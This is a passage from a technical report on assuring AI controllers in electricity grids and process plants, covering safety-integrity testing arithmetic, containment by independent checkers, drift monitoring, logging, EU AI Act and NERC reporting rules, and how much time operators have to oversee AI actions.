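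| SIL | Low demand: must fail less often than | High or continuous demand: must fail dangerously less often than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 demands | Once in 100,000 hours |
| 2 | 1 in 100 demands | Once in 1 million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 demands | Once in 10 million hours |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 demands | Once in 100 million hours |

A poor AI controller can undermine a good safety function by triggering it too often. Suppose a SIL 2 pressure shutdown fails once in 200 demands. If the conventional controller causes one demand every two years, the shutdown will fail about once in 400 years. If a learned controller causes ten demands a year, it will fail about once in 20 years. At that rate the function also no longer counts as low-demand, so the owner has to assess it against the limits on failures per hour instead.

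IEC 61508 ties a safety integrity level (SIL) to how engineers specify, design and review a system, as well as to its failure rate. This matters for software because it doesn't wear out at random as a relay does, but contains mistakes that reappear under the same conditions. A trained model does too, but it has no written specification that a reviewer could check it against. TR 5469 adds that safety measures in conventional software are usually separable, so engineers can test each one by itself. In a learned model, training examples added to fix one hazard can weaken the response to another.

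### Why testing takes 34 years

If a system fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ failures per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without such a failure is e^(−λn). Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 ÷ n, or about 3/n

If a system runs for n hours without a dangerous failure, its owner can be 95% confident that the dangerous failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. To show fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, the limit for SIL 1, the lowest level, the system has to run for 300,000 hours without one, or about 34 years. SIL 2 would take about 340 years and SIL 4 about 34,000. A single failure during the test raises the SIL 1 requirement to about 474,000 hours, or 54 years.

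Real trials are far shorter. The first direct trial at Yokkaichi lasted 35 days, or 840 hours. Even if no dangerous failure occurred, the trial alone shows only that the rate is probably below one every 280 hours, or about 12 days. A year without a dangerous failure would lower that limit to one in about four months. The controller may be much safer than these limits, but trials of these lengths can't show it.

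Running many copies at once shortens the calendar time. With 100 identical controllers, 300,000 hours takes 125 days, but a test that short can miss winter. In a simulation running at 1,000 times real speed, one copy can complete the 300,000 hours in less than two weeks, although the result then applies to the simulated plant.

Retraining also weakens the evidence, because hours without a failure are evidence only about the version of the model that was running. If a controller retrains every night, no version runs for more than 24 hours, and a day without failures only puts an upper limit of about one failure per eight hours on that version's failure rate. The owner could argue that successive versions behave alike, but the failure count doesn't prove it.

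Testing is more efficient when it concentrates on dangerous conditions. TR 5469 suggests including rare, high-impact events in proportion to their risk rather than their frequency. Suppose a controller can send a dangerous command only while a sensor is faulty, which is the case for one hour in 10,000. If it sends no dangerous command in 3,000 simulated hours of faulty readings, its failure rate in those conditions is probably below one in 1,000 hours, and its overall rate is then below one in 10 million hours. Four months of simulated time is enough to support this figure, but the figure is wrong if the controller can also send a dangerous command during some other event that nobody thought to simulate.

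### Why assurance rests on containment

Demand-based tests are much quicker. If a shutdown function works 300 times in a row under realistic conditions, the owner can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one in 100 demands, the SIL 2 limit. A test rig can run those demands in a day or two. Engineers can test a checker the same way, because they can create dangerous commands on purpose.

Suppose the AI runs for 3,000 hours, or about four months, without sending a dangerous command, and the checker rejects all 3,000 dangerous commands it is given on a test rig. The AI then probably sends fewer than one dangerous command per 1,000 hours, and the checker probably lets through fewer than one in 1,000. If the two fail independently, we can be at least 90% confident that fewer than one dangerous command per million hours will reach the equipment. Showing this by running the complete system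 would take about 340 years.

The checker's independence from the AI matters most. If they share a sensor, the checker may pass the same commands that the AI gets wrong, and their combined failure rate could be as high as one in 1,000 hours. The test commands also have to resemble mistakes the AI might make. Rejecting a request for 900 MW at a 300 MW station is easy, so a request for 33 MW too much on a day with unusual power flows is a more useful test.

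Testing the AI alone can therefore rule out frequent dangerous failures and expose particular weaknesses, but it can't show that such failures are as rare as a safety system requires, so most of the assurance has to come from the containment. TR 5469 likewise favors an architecture that tolerates failures over one that only tries to improve the AI. Under IEC 61511, the owner of a conventional control system already may not assume that it causes danger less than once in 100,000 hours, however good its record, unless the system itself meets the standard for safety equipment.

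However, containment only protects against harms that someone has defined as limits. A controller can stay inside every limit and still waste fuel, wear out equipment or trip a line often enough to leave customers without power. For these problems the AI's own performance matters, and ordinary trials can reasonably measure it because the failures are frequent enough to count.

### From test rig to live equipment

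CISA and its partner agencies recommend testing AI in stages. Testing starts on purpose-built infrastructure, where simple simulations allow quick changes, and then moves to more realistic non-production equipment, including hardware in the loop. The AI should enter production, for further testing, only after enough testing on that equipment. The table divides the production stage in two, in line with the shadow mode described earlier.

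| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The AI software | Obvious mistakes, and responses to thousands of faults | Delays and faults that the simulator leaves out |
| Hardware in the loop | The AI, checker and local controllers | Slow responses, incompatible messages, failed switches to the fallback | Physical behaviour that the simulated plant gets wrong |
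| Live data, no write authority | The plant and its sensors | Poor data and unusual local conditions | The effects of the AI's own commands |
| Closed loop within narrow limits | Everything | How the plant responds to the AI | Rare events |

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects a real controller to a computer that imitates the plant. The computer produces the electrical signals that real sensors would send and changes them in response to the controller's commands. The test can reveal, for example, that a model takes three seconds to answer on the substation's older computer, compared with 0.2 seconds on a developer's server. CISA lists such delays among the safety effects to test for, and notes that software versions of controllers can speed up tests that don't need to model physical effects.

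The owner also needs evidence that the simulator is reliable. Under TR 5469, the owner should ask whether the simulator suits the purpose, can reveal the faults of interest, and has correct code, and how closely its results match real measurements. A learned controller may also have trained in the same simulator and picked up behavior that works only there, so the final tests are better run in a simulator built by a different team.

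The tests should follow from the owner's analysis of what could go wrong. For the battery dispatcher, one hazard is that a bad load reading causes heavy charging at the evening peak. TR 5469 lists four criteria for the test data.

- The data must include this hazard at all.
- They should cover its main variations, such as a reading that is too low, frozen or missing.
- There should be enough cases, from enough different days and seasons, to represent the states the feeder can be in.
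- Small changes that make no difference to an engineer, such as a slightly different temperature, shouldn't change the result.

The fallback needs testing too, because an owner who has never switched to it under load can't be sure it works. On the rig, engineers can disconnect the network cable, freeze a sensor, stop the AI program and flood the checker with commands, preferably while the simulated plant is close to a limit. CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds for returning to non-AI control and including the ways to bypass or replace the AI in the plant's safety and incident procedures.

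False alarms also count as failures if the AI can stop equipment. Suppose a model trips a generator when it predicts a breakdown, and wrongly does so in 0.1% of the hours when the generator is healthy. That is about nine needless trips a year. If the generator breaks down once a year, roughly nine out of ten trips will be mistakes. CISA and its partners therefore want owners to compare false positives with how often the real event occurs.

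The test rig must have no route to live equipment, because a single misconfigured connection could carry a test command to a real breaker. Production data should also stay off the rig, since CISA and its partners advise against exposing it in test environments.

### Language models and safety decisions

CISA and its partners say that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT), because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information.

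*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, a briefing from the International Society of Automation, reaches a similar conclusion for control. It rules out generative AI for autonomous control of high-consequence systems, but would allow it where a person makes the final decision. Suppliers including ABB, Honeywell and Schneider Electric took part in the working group behind the briefing, so this view comes partly from within the industry.

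The briefing's reasoning is less convincing than its conclusion. It draws a "bright line" between deterministic machine learning, which gives the same output for the same input, and generative AI, which may not. But removing most of the randomness from a language model makes its answers repeatable, not necessarily correct. A neural network that controls a valve may also be repeatable and still do something dangerous in a state that nobody tested. TR 5469 notes that although many trained systems are deterministic, engineers usually have to describe their performance statistically.

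A more useful question is how well engineers can limit the system's inputs and outputs. A valve controller might read 20 sensors and produce one number. A language model accepts almost any text, and two ways of phrasing the same request might lead to different actions. If the model could only choose between four approved set points, a checker could contain it as well as it could contain any other controller, but a simpler program could probably make that choice too.

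### Standards for AI in safety functions

TR 5469 sorts AI by how it relates to the safety function. It gives the following main usage levels as an example.

| Level | Where the AI is |
|---|---|
| A | Inside the safety system, either making decisions (A1) or only helping, for example with diagnostics (A2) |
| B | Only in the tools that engineers use to develop the safety system |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly |
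| D | Outside, with enough separation to have no effect on it |

It also divides the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I. For class II, developers need additional methods to cover what those standards miss. For class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. A neural network is likely to be in class II or III, although the ordinary code that runs it can be class I.

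A learned controller with a separate shutdown system belongs at level C rather than level D if its mistakes cause more shutdowns, because TR 5469 gives a change in the demand on a safety system as an example of level C. The scheme allows learning during operation only at level D. On this reading, a controller that retrains every night on a live plant needs either much stronger separation or a fixed model.

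TR 5469 describes methods but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements in its first part and examples in its third. According to the proposal for the successor, BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems*, existing general safety standards don't cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. The comment period on a draft of the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026.

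The third edition of IEC 61508 will depend on this work. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* covers class I software directly, and class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It excludes class III software, although a SIL can still apply to the hardware that runs it. IEC registered the final text of the software part for approval in June 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

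An owner who wants a neural network inside a safety function therefore has little to certify it against yet. This is less of a problem if the AI stays outside the safety function, because the conventional shutdown system can meet the existing standard by itself.

Japan has guidance aimed more directly at process plants. Its economy and labour ministries and its fire agency published *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* in 2020 and revised them the next year. The guidelines start from what the plant needs, use this to define what the AI component must achieve, and then set requirements for its data and model. If a plant uses AI to predict the thickness of pipe walls, the need might be to replace a pipe before it leaks. The component would then need a limit on how far it may overestimate the thickness, and its training data would need to include the pipes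 that corrode fastest. This is a good way to prevent a team from reporting an average accuracy that has little to do with leaks, but it doesn't remove the limits of testing.

### Evidence from the provider and the deployer

A product that is suitable in principle can still be unsafe because of how a utility installs it, so EPRI wants separate evidence from the provider and the deployer. The table applies this idea to a closed-loop voltage controller. Some entries come from EPRI's lists, and the others follow from the tests described above.

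| Question | Evidence from the provider | Evidence from the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| What is it for? | Intended purpose, product version and known limitations | The feeders and equipment it will control |
| Does it work? | Validation results, including failures | Results on the utility's own data and test rig |
| What can it change? | The commands the product can send | The permissions of the account it actually uses |
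| What contains it? | Built-in limits, and how to disable the AI | The local checker, fallback and relay settings |
| Who responds to a fault? | Support commitments and warnings about new faults | Trained staff, operating procedures and an incident plan |

Suppose two utilities buy the same controller. At the first, the controller's account can adjust transformers only within a narrow range, and a separate device blocks settings that would raise the voltage too far. At the second, the installer has also given the account access to the relay settings. The provider's evidence is the same for both, but only the first installation has effective containment.

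CISA and its partners suggest that owners ask suppliers where they host their models, whether the product can work without a constant internet connection, and under what conditions the operator can turn off AI features. The contract should commit suppliers to their answers and require them to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

Some providers refuse to share details of their training data or failed tests. The utility can still use the product in a limited role if it assumes that the AI may send any command its account allows, at the worst possible time. If the limits, checker and relays keep the equipment safe under that assumption, the missing information matters mostly for judging how well the product will perform. If they don't, the utility should withhold write authority.

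The two sets of evidence also have to refer to the same version of the software. EPRI plans to publish test protocols in the second six months of its roadmap. In the following six months, it plans to publish templates for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Even if a template includes the version number, someone at the utility still has to check that the software on the substation's computer is the version the provider tested.

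## Monitoring and records once the system is running

An AI system that passed every test before approval can still drift once it is running. According to EPRI's *SAFERai.power*, the causes include the weather, network layout, daily demand patterns and the behaviour of customers' batteries and solar panels.

The best-known case of a model becoming less accurate in service dates from spring 2020, when the first COVID-19 lockdowns closed offices and factories within days. In several countries, models trained on earlier years forecast too much electricity demand until staff corrected the forecasts. The error was easy to spot because grid operators measure actual demand continuously. Public accounts of learned controllers that degraded in service are much scarcer, though suppliers have little reason to publish them.

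Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, estimates that a one-degree error in the temperature forecast can change the power it needs by about 100 megawatts (MW), according to Utility Dive. Buying emergency power to cover the gap can cost up to $100,000 an hour.

### Five signals

| What the utility watches | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs outside the training range | Conditions the model has never seen | Unfamiliar combinations of ordinary values |
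| Output error | Drift, whatever the cause | Errors that nobody can check until much later |
| Commands the checker rejects | Plans that no longer suit the equipment | Bad commands within the limits |
| Operator overrides | Advice that people think is wrong | Bad advice that people accept |
| Response time | An overloaded computer or slow data link | Wrong answers that arrive on time |

Output error is the most direct signal, but the utility can measure it only if it knows the right answer. For a demand forecast, it knows actual demand by the next day. A prediction that a generator will fail within 30 days can take a month to check, and if a crew replaces the suspect part first, the utility may never learn whether the generator would have failed. For a controller, there is often no single correct command, so the utility has to monitor results such as energy use or how often the equipment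 comes close to a limit.

Inputs are available immediately, but checking each one separately can miss combinations absent from the training data. For example, the data may cover temperatures from −10 to 30°C and loads from 3 to 9 MW but include no 9 MW load on a mild day.

The outputs can also be unusual in themselves. In an example from CISA and its partners, a maintenance model predicts equipment downtime, and statistical process control flags outliers among the predictions. This method, which comes from factory quality control, measures how much a result normally varies and raises an alarm when new results don't fit the pattern. The agencies don't specify a rule for the alarm, so the utility has to choose one.

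### A drift alarm on one feeder

The battery dispatcher forecasts the evening peak on a feeder that can carry 10 MW. Over the first 100 evenings after approval, the error (actual peak minus forecast) averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2 MW. The utility plots each new error on a control chart and sets two alarm rules:

- one error of more than three standard deviations, or 0.6 MW
- eight errors in a row on the same side of zero

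The first rule catches sudden faults and the second catches slow drift. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the first gives a false alarm about once in 370 evenings and the second about once in 255. Together they give two or three false alarms a year. Real forecasts will probably produce more, because a warm week can push several errors in the same direction.

One Monday in May, a crew transfers 200 homes to this feeder while it repairs the neighbouring one. Nobody updates the dispatcher's data. The errors over the next eight evenings, in megawatts, are:

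+0.3, +0.2, +0.4, +0.1, +0.5, +0.3, +0.2, +0.4

None of them exceeds 0.6 MW, but all eight are positive, so the second rule raises an alarm the following Monday. The rejected commands are also evidence of a problem, since the checker, which uses live readings, has blocked 11 charging commands during the week instead of the usual two. The feeder has stayed within its limit only because the checker has been compensating for a bad forecast.

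Under the approval, either alarm takes the dispatcher out of closed loop, and the batteries switch to their fallback, a fixed overnight charging schedule. Because the utility settled this in advance, nobody on the evening shift has to decide whether an average error of 0.3 MW is serious enough to make the switch.

An engineer checks the load meter first, since a faulty meter would produce the same chart. The feeders' readings add up to the substation's total, so the meter is probably right. The engineer then finds the transfer in the switching records. Eight evenings of data are too few to retrain the model, so the engineer adds the 200 homes' past meter readings to the feeder's history and retrains the model on the combined data.

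The new version has to pass the fixed tests from the original approval, then run for 20 evenings without write authority. If its errors still have a standard deviation of 0.2 MW and there is no remaining bias, their average should fall within about 0.09 MW of zero (2 × 0.2 ÷ √20). A bias of 0.3 MW would therefore be obvious, while one of 0.05 MW could easily go unnoticed but would matter little on a 10 MW feeder.

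Revalidation takes about three weeks, and by then the crew may have finished the repair and moved the homes back, which would make the new forecast too high. A better long-term solution is to send switching records to the dispatcher automatically.

The chart's baseline should also stay fixed until an engineer decides to change it. If the software keeps recalculating the baseline from the latest evenings, it will follow a slow enough drift in the errors, and the alarm will never go off.

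### Why most alarms can be false

A model that detects equipment faults can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a fault is present on one in 1,000 equipment-days (one machine observed for one day). The model detects 95% of faults and raises a false alarm on 2% of healthy days. Over 100,000 equipment-days:

- 100 have a fault, and the model detects 95 of them
- 99,900 are healthy, and the model raises a false alarm on 1,998 of them

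Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms (about 4.5%) are real. The false alarms come from a group almost a thousand times larger than the one that produces real alarms, so even a low error rate produces many more false alarms than real ones.

A utility with 500 such machines would get about ten alarms a day and a real one roughly every two days. Checking each alarm for half an hour would take about five hours a day. An operator who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right more than 95% of the time, so the habit would be easy to learn. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

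The utility could raise the threshold so that the model sounds an alarm only on stronger evidence. Suppose this cuts false alarms to 0.2% of healthy days but reduces detection to 80%. About 29% of alarms would then be real, but the model would miss 20 faults instead of five. The table compares the two settings, assuming a check costs $500 and a missed fault costs $200,000.

| Threshold | Alarms that staff check | Faults missed | Total cost |
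|---|---|---|---|
| Low | All 2,093 | 5 | $2.0 million |
| High | All 280 | 20 | $4.1 million |
| Low | Half, at random | About 53 | $11.0 million |

If staff check every alarm, the low threshold is the better choice because missed faults are so expensive. But if they get tired of false alarms and check only half of them, it becomes by far the worst. The utility therefore has to set the threshold by how many alarms its staff will investigate, which the model's test results don't measure.

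Adding a second test can work better than raising the threshold. If software checks each alarm against a separate vibration sensor that detects 90% of faults and gives false alarms 5% of the time, about 86 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half are real. The two tests together miss only about 14 or 15 faults. This works only if the two tests' errors are independent.

False drift alarms add up in the same way. A control chart that gives a false alarm every 150 evenings is tolerable on one feeder, but with charts on 40 feeders, the control room would get a false alarm about every four days.

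### What a usable log holds

CISA and its partners recommend recording the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. To find out why something went wrong, an investigator also needs to know which version of the model was running and what people did with its output. The table shows a possible record for the dispatcher in the mode where an operator approves each plan.

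| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 17:15:04 | The order of events |
| Inputs | Feeder load 6.0 MW, batteries 35% full | What information the model had |
| Model and settings | Version 4.2, feeder limit 10 MW | Whether an update changed its behaviour |
| Output | Charge at 3 MW | What the AI proposed |
| Checker's result | Passed | Whether the containment worked |
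| Identity | The dispatcher's own account | Whether software or a person sent the command |
| Person's response | Approved after two seconds | Whether anyone could have checked it |

At 17:22, a relay disconnects the overloaded feeder. The investigator finds that a separate substation meter recorded 8.5 MW at 17:15, so the dispatcher's reading of 6.0 MW was wrong and the charging took the feeder to 11.5 MW. When the investigator reruns version 4.2 with the correct reading, it proposes only 1.2 MW, which points to the sensor as the cause. The checker passed the command because it used the same sensor, and the operator approved the command too quickly to have compared it with anything else.

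The investigator reran the model with one input changed and found a fault that the utility can fix, without needing to know how the neural network arrived at 3 MW. But if the dispatcher had used the operator's login, the control system's records would make it look as though the operator had chosen the charging rate.

Rerunning the system requires a saved copy of the model and its settings. *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) says AI systems are hard to reproduce because their behaviour depends on data, configurations and policies as well as on models that can give different outputs for the same input. For an agent built on a language model, the log would also need the full request, the documents the agent retrieved, and every command it sent to other software. Even with these records, a second run might produce a different result.

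The supplier may hold much of this evidence. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation with the duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Piernot's examples are hiring and credit decisions, but a utility whose supplier hosts the model has the same problem. If the supplier deletes version 4.2 when it releases 4.3, the investigator can't rerun the old version. The utility's contract can require the supplier to keep old versions for a fixed period.

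Limited storage rarely justifies a missing log. A controller that reads 2,000 sensors every five minutes takes 576,000 readings a day. At eight bytes each, the readings fill less than five megabytes a day, or about 1.7 gigabytes a year. Video from inspection drones needs far more space, so a utility might keep only the images that led to a decision.

Many utilities may still be unable to carry out such an investigation. The summary of Wilden's article of 22 October 2026 attributes the claim that most couldn't do so to an unnamed expert and cites no survey. The claim is best treated as an informed opinion, but it is believable, since a utility can't keep proper logs for AI it doesn't know it has, and New York's regulators say the extent of AI use in the state's utilities "remains unclear".

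### Changes that require new tests

A drift alarm detects a change after it has affected the results. The utility can test the system before any change that it makes itself or learns about in advance.

| Change | What may no longer hold | Minimum response |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Test results for the old version | Repeat the fixed tests and compare the two versions |
| New network layout | The forecast and the checker's model of the grid | Test both on the new layout, then set a new baseline for the charts |
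| Wider permissions | The consequence and autonomy grades | Regrade the system and review it before granting them |
| Supplier's update | Potentially anything | Treat it as a new version, even if the supplier calls it minor |

With good logs, these tests take much less work. For a dispatcher that makes a plan every five minutes, 30 days of logs contain 8,640 decisions. The utility can run the new version on the same inputs and have an engineer look at the plans that differ most from the old ones. If the two versions disagree mainly on hot evenings, the engineer knows where to test further. The comparison can't show what the new version's plans would have done to the feeder, because the batteries followed the old version's plans.

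EPRI plans to publish step-by-step monitoring instructions (runbooks) in the second six months of its roadmap. It also intends its protocols to cover drift monitoring and the events that should trigger revalidation. Until then, each utility has to set its own limits.

### Logs and incident reports under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That is short for a grid, because if a model starts to drift in one winter and causes an overload in the next, the logs from the start of the problem may be gone. Keeping at least two years of a controller's logs seems sensible, since they take up little space.

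Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers must also report serious incidents to the national authorities. According to the law firm Freshfields, an incident can qualify if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure.

The word "irreversible" could exclude most blackouts. If an AI error cuts off a city for six hours and crews then restore the supply, the disruption is serious but arguably not irreversible. The provider might have to report the outage only if it badly hurt someone or seriously damaged property.

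Reporting deadlines range from two to 15 days depending on the type of incident, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The two-day limit covers disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may not know about an incident until the utility tells it, so the Act requires deployers to inform the provider immediately. Before notifying the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect an investigation of the causes. The utility can still switch to the fallback at once, but someone should save a copy of the model and its settings before anyone repairs the system.

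Article 73 of the EU AI Act falls under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But under *Article 113*, as amended, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk and those that require logs apply only from 2 December 2027. So a grid company's supplier probably has nothing to report under Article 73 before then.

If a provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 addresses this overlap, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Reporting each incident only once saves work, but the authorities that oversee AI could see few of the failures on the grid.

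### CIP-008 and failures without an attacker

In North America, NERC's CIP-008 requires utilities to have a response plan for cyber security incidents that affect high- and medium-rated BES Cyber Systems. Once a utility determines that an incident is reportable, it must notify the electricity industry's information-sharing centre and, in the United States, CISA within one hour. For a failed attempt to compromise a system, it has until the end of the next day. It must also keep records of these incidents.

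CIP-008, a NERC standard, defines an incident as a malicious act or suspicious event. Ordinary drift is neither, so the standard does not cover a line trip caused by a learned controller whose training data is out of date. If the trip causes a large enough outage, another NERC standard, EOP-004, requires a report. At a large utility, one threshold is an uncontrolled loss of 300 MW of customer demand for 15 minutes or more during a grid emergency. Many AI failures therefore do not have to be reported outside the utility.

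At first, a drifting controller and a hacked one can look much the same. If the AI dispatcher suddenly orders every battery to charge at 18:00, the control room has good reason to be suspicious. A log that records the model version, inputs and account behind each command may let staff quickly rule out an intruder. Without such a log, the utility might report an attack that never happened or, worse, dismiss a real one as a software fault.

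State regulators could fill part of the gap. New York's utilities will have to report on their AI operations twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Under the state's order, the commission will also collect their policies and procedures and compare them with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. The reports would be more useful if they also included how often and why each system switched to its fallback, since a single utility may see too few failures to notice a fault in a product used across the state.

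## Human oversight: what a person in the control room can do

When a drift alarm goes off or the system switches to its fallback, someone in the control room usually has to decide what to do. NERC believes the operator should have the final input when AI supports real-time operation. CISA and its partners advise limiting active AI control without a person in the loop, both for safety and because AI may respond too slowly. Where AI does change control logic by itself, they recommend requiring a person to step in under certain conditions, such as when a separate sensor's reading crosses a safety threshold.

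Neither position is binding, and neither specifies how much time or information the operator needs to have a meaningful final say. The EU's AI Act is more detailed and will be binding once its high-risk rules apply to grid systems in December 2027.

### Article 14, clause by clause

The table paraphrases the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The last column applies each clause to a control room.

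| Clause | Requirement | What it could mean for an operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider designs the system, including its screens, so that people can oversee it effectively | The display shows what the software is doing and plans to do |
| 2 | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in intended use and foreseeable misuse | Foreseeable misuse arguably includes approving everything on a busy night |
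| 3 | Measures match the risks, the level of autonomy and the context. The provider builds them in or identifies them for the deployer | The supplier builds the off switch, and the utility trains the crew |
| 4(a) | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies | The operator knows that the training data contains no ice storms |
| 4(b) | They can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Training and screens that prompt a second look |
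| 4(c) | They can interpret the output correctly | The operator knows whether "80%" is the chance of a fault or the load on a line |
| 4(d) | They can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Refusing a plan needs no manager's permission |
| 4(e) | They can intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | One action hands control to the fallback |
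| 5 | Two competent people separately verify a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it | Doesn't apply to grid control |

In the Act, autonomy matters most in Clause 3. A system's level of autonomy affects how much oversight a high-risk system needs, though it doesn't decide whether the system is high-risk. An advisory system and a closed-loop controller in the same legal class can therefore need different oversight measures.

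According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, clause 5 is the only part of the Act that prescribes a number of people. For a grid, the provider and the utility have to decide for themselves whether one operator on a night shift is enough.

The main weakness of Article 14 is that it requires a system that people are able to oversee but sets no test of how well they do it, such as the share of bad recommendations that operators catch. Clause 4(b) requires only that operators can remain aware of over-reliance, and an operator who is aware of it can still approve a bad plan at the end of a 12-hour shift. Some experiments with grid staff suggest that people do improve on an AI's decisions, so a forum post, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, goes too far in arguing that there is no evidence that oversight works.

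### The time a person has

Whether an operator can prevent harm depends first on arithmetic:

time for the person = time before harm − time the equipment needs to respond

The person has to notice the problem, understand it and act within that time. The table compares three kinds of action. The times for protection follow from how fast relays and people react. The other times are illustrative because they vary with the grid and the crew.

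| | Dispatch recommendation | Voltage correction | Protection action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before harm | 20 minutes | 2 minutes | About 50 milliseconds |
| Equipment response | 5 minutes | 30 seconds | Most of the 50 milliseconds |
| Time for the person | 15 minutes | 90 seconds | Almost none |
| To notice | 1 minute | 20 seconds | About 200 milliseconds, merely to react |
| To understand | 4 minutes | 60 seconds | Not possible in time |
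| To act | 1 minute | 10 seconds | Not possible in time |
| Realistic oversight | Approval | Veto at best | Limits set beforehand |

In the dispatch case, a line will overload in 20 minutes unless a power station cuts its output by 50 megawatts. The station can change its output by 10 megawatts a minute, so the cut takes five minutes. That leaves 15 minutes for the operator, who needs six, so the margin is nine minutes. Approval is practical here, but not if the recommendation comes too late. If the software takes ten minutes to detect the problem, the operator has five minutes left, one fewer than needed.

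Refusing bad advice also takes longer than accepting good advice, because the operator then needs another plan. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) sketches how an operator could use AI to find a plan at TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany. After an unplanned outage, the operator would narrow the AI's search to one region, set a time limit of under five minutes, and choose among the results.

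Suppose the operator in the dispatch case spends one minute noticing the recommendation and four finding out that it is wrong. A new calculation takes five minutes, checking the result another four, and entering it one. That uses up all 15 minutes. A utility that plans only for the time needed to approve a recommendation will leave its operators too little time to reject and replace a wrong one.

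The voltage correction leaves no spare time. Solar panels are pushing up the voltage on a local network, and a transformer needs 30 seconds to change its setting. Waiting for approval could easily make the correction late. Giving the operator a veto instead avoids that delay, but the operator still needs 80 seconds to notice and understand a proposal before objecting, and will probably stop only glaring mistakes.

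Even a veto works only for occasional large corrections. With a controller that adjusts 40 feeders every minute, the operator can only set its permitted range beforehand or switch it off, as at the chilled-water plants. If a bad adjustment gets through, customers would have the wrong voltage for the 120 seconds it takes to notice, understand and reverse it, including 30 seconds for the transformer.

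A person can't react fast enough to veto a protection trip. The simplest human reaction to a light takes about a fifth of a second, four times the time allowed for the relay and breaker to clear a fault. People can oversee protection only by approving its settings in advance and studying its trips afterwards.

### Moving the decision earlier

Approving limits or plans in advance can help with slower actions too. In two sessions in TenneT's control room, Koster and colleagues had senior and regional operators think aloud as they worked. The operators' decisions depended on how much time they had and how predictable the grid was. They have plenty of time a day ahead, when the weather forecasts may disagree, but little time to study the problem in real time, when it is clear.

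The researchers therefore propose a different kind of cooperation for each period:

- A day ahead, the operator and the AI prepare groups of plans for different weather forecasts, without committing to any.
- During the day, they agree on a staggered set of actions that the operator can adopt as conditions tighten.
- In real time, the AI searches quickly within limits the operator sets, and the operator picks one plan.

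A utility could go further and let software carry out a plan that the operator approved earlier. For example, at 14:00 the operator might authorise a cut of up to 50 megawatts at one power station if a particular line exceeds 95% of its limit that evening. When the line does so at 18:10, the software acts at once. The operator used judgement in approving the plan, but without knowing what else would be happening at 18:10, so the approval should expire the same evening, or sooner if the grid's layout changes. In the TenneT design, the software alerts the operator when conditions go beyond the plan's limits.

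All of this is still a design, and Koster and colleagues haven't tested whether it improves decisions. TenneT already uses a simpler tool, GridOptions, which recommends ways to prevent overloads over the next 24 hours. It shows evidence for and against several options, so the operator can weigh them instead of being given a single proposal to accept.

### When AI advice helps

Some experiments do show people and AI doing better together. *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of an AI recommender at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Using a standard test grid with 118 connection points, operations engineering staff chose actions to prevent overloads and voltage problems if a piece of equipment failed. A penalty score measured the cost and risk of those actions.

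People with the recommender scored better than the AI alone in 83% of scenarios. They matched or beat people without it in 57% and did worse in the other 43%. In this experiment, adding a person to the AI helped much more than giving a person the AI. The tool is at least three years old, and a stronger one could change both figures.

Results from process-plant simulators are more favourable to AI advice. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), 47 chemical engineering students ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through three equipment failures of 15 to 18 minutes each. About half had an AI system that recommended procedures and specific control values. They reacted and recovered faster, followed the correct procedure more accurately and found the workload lighter. But the final outcomes, such as a plant shutdown or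 an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups.

Abbas and colleagues also describe a 2012 experiment in which 32 graduate students used a support system to identify the right procedure for abnormal events at a nuclear plant. Errors and decision time both fell by 25%.

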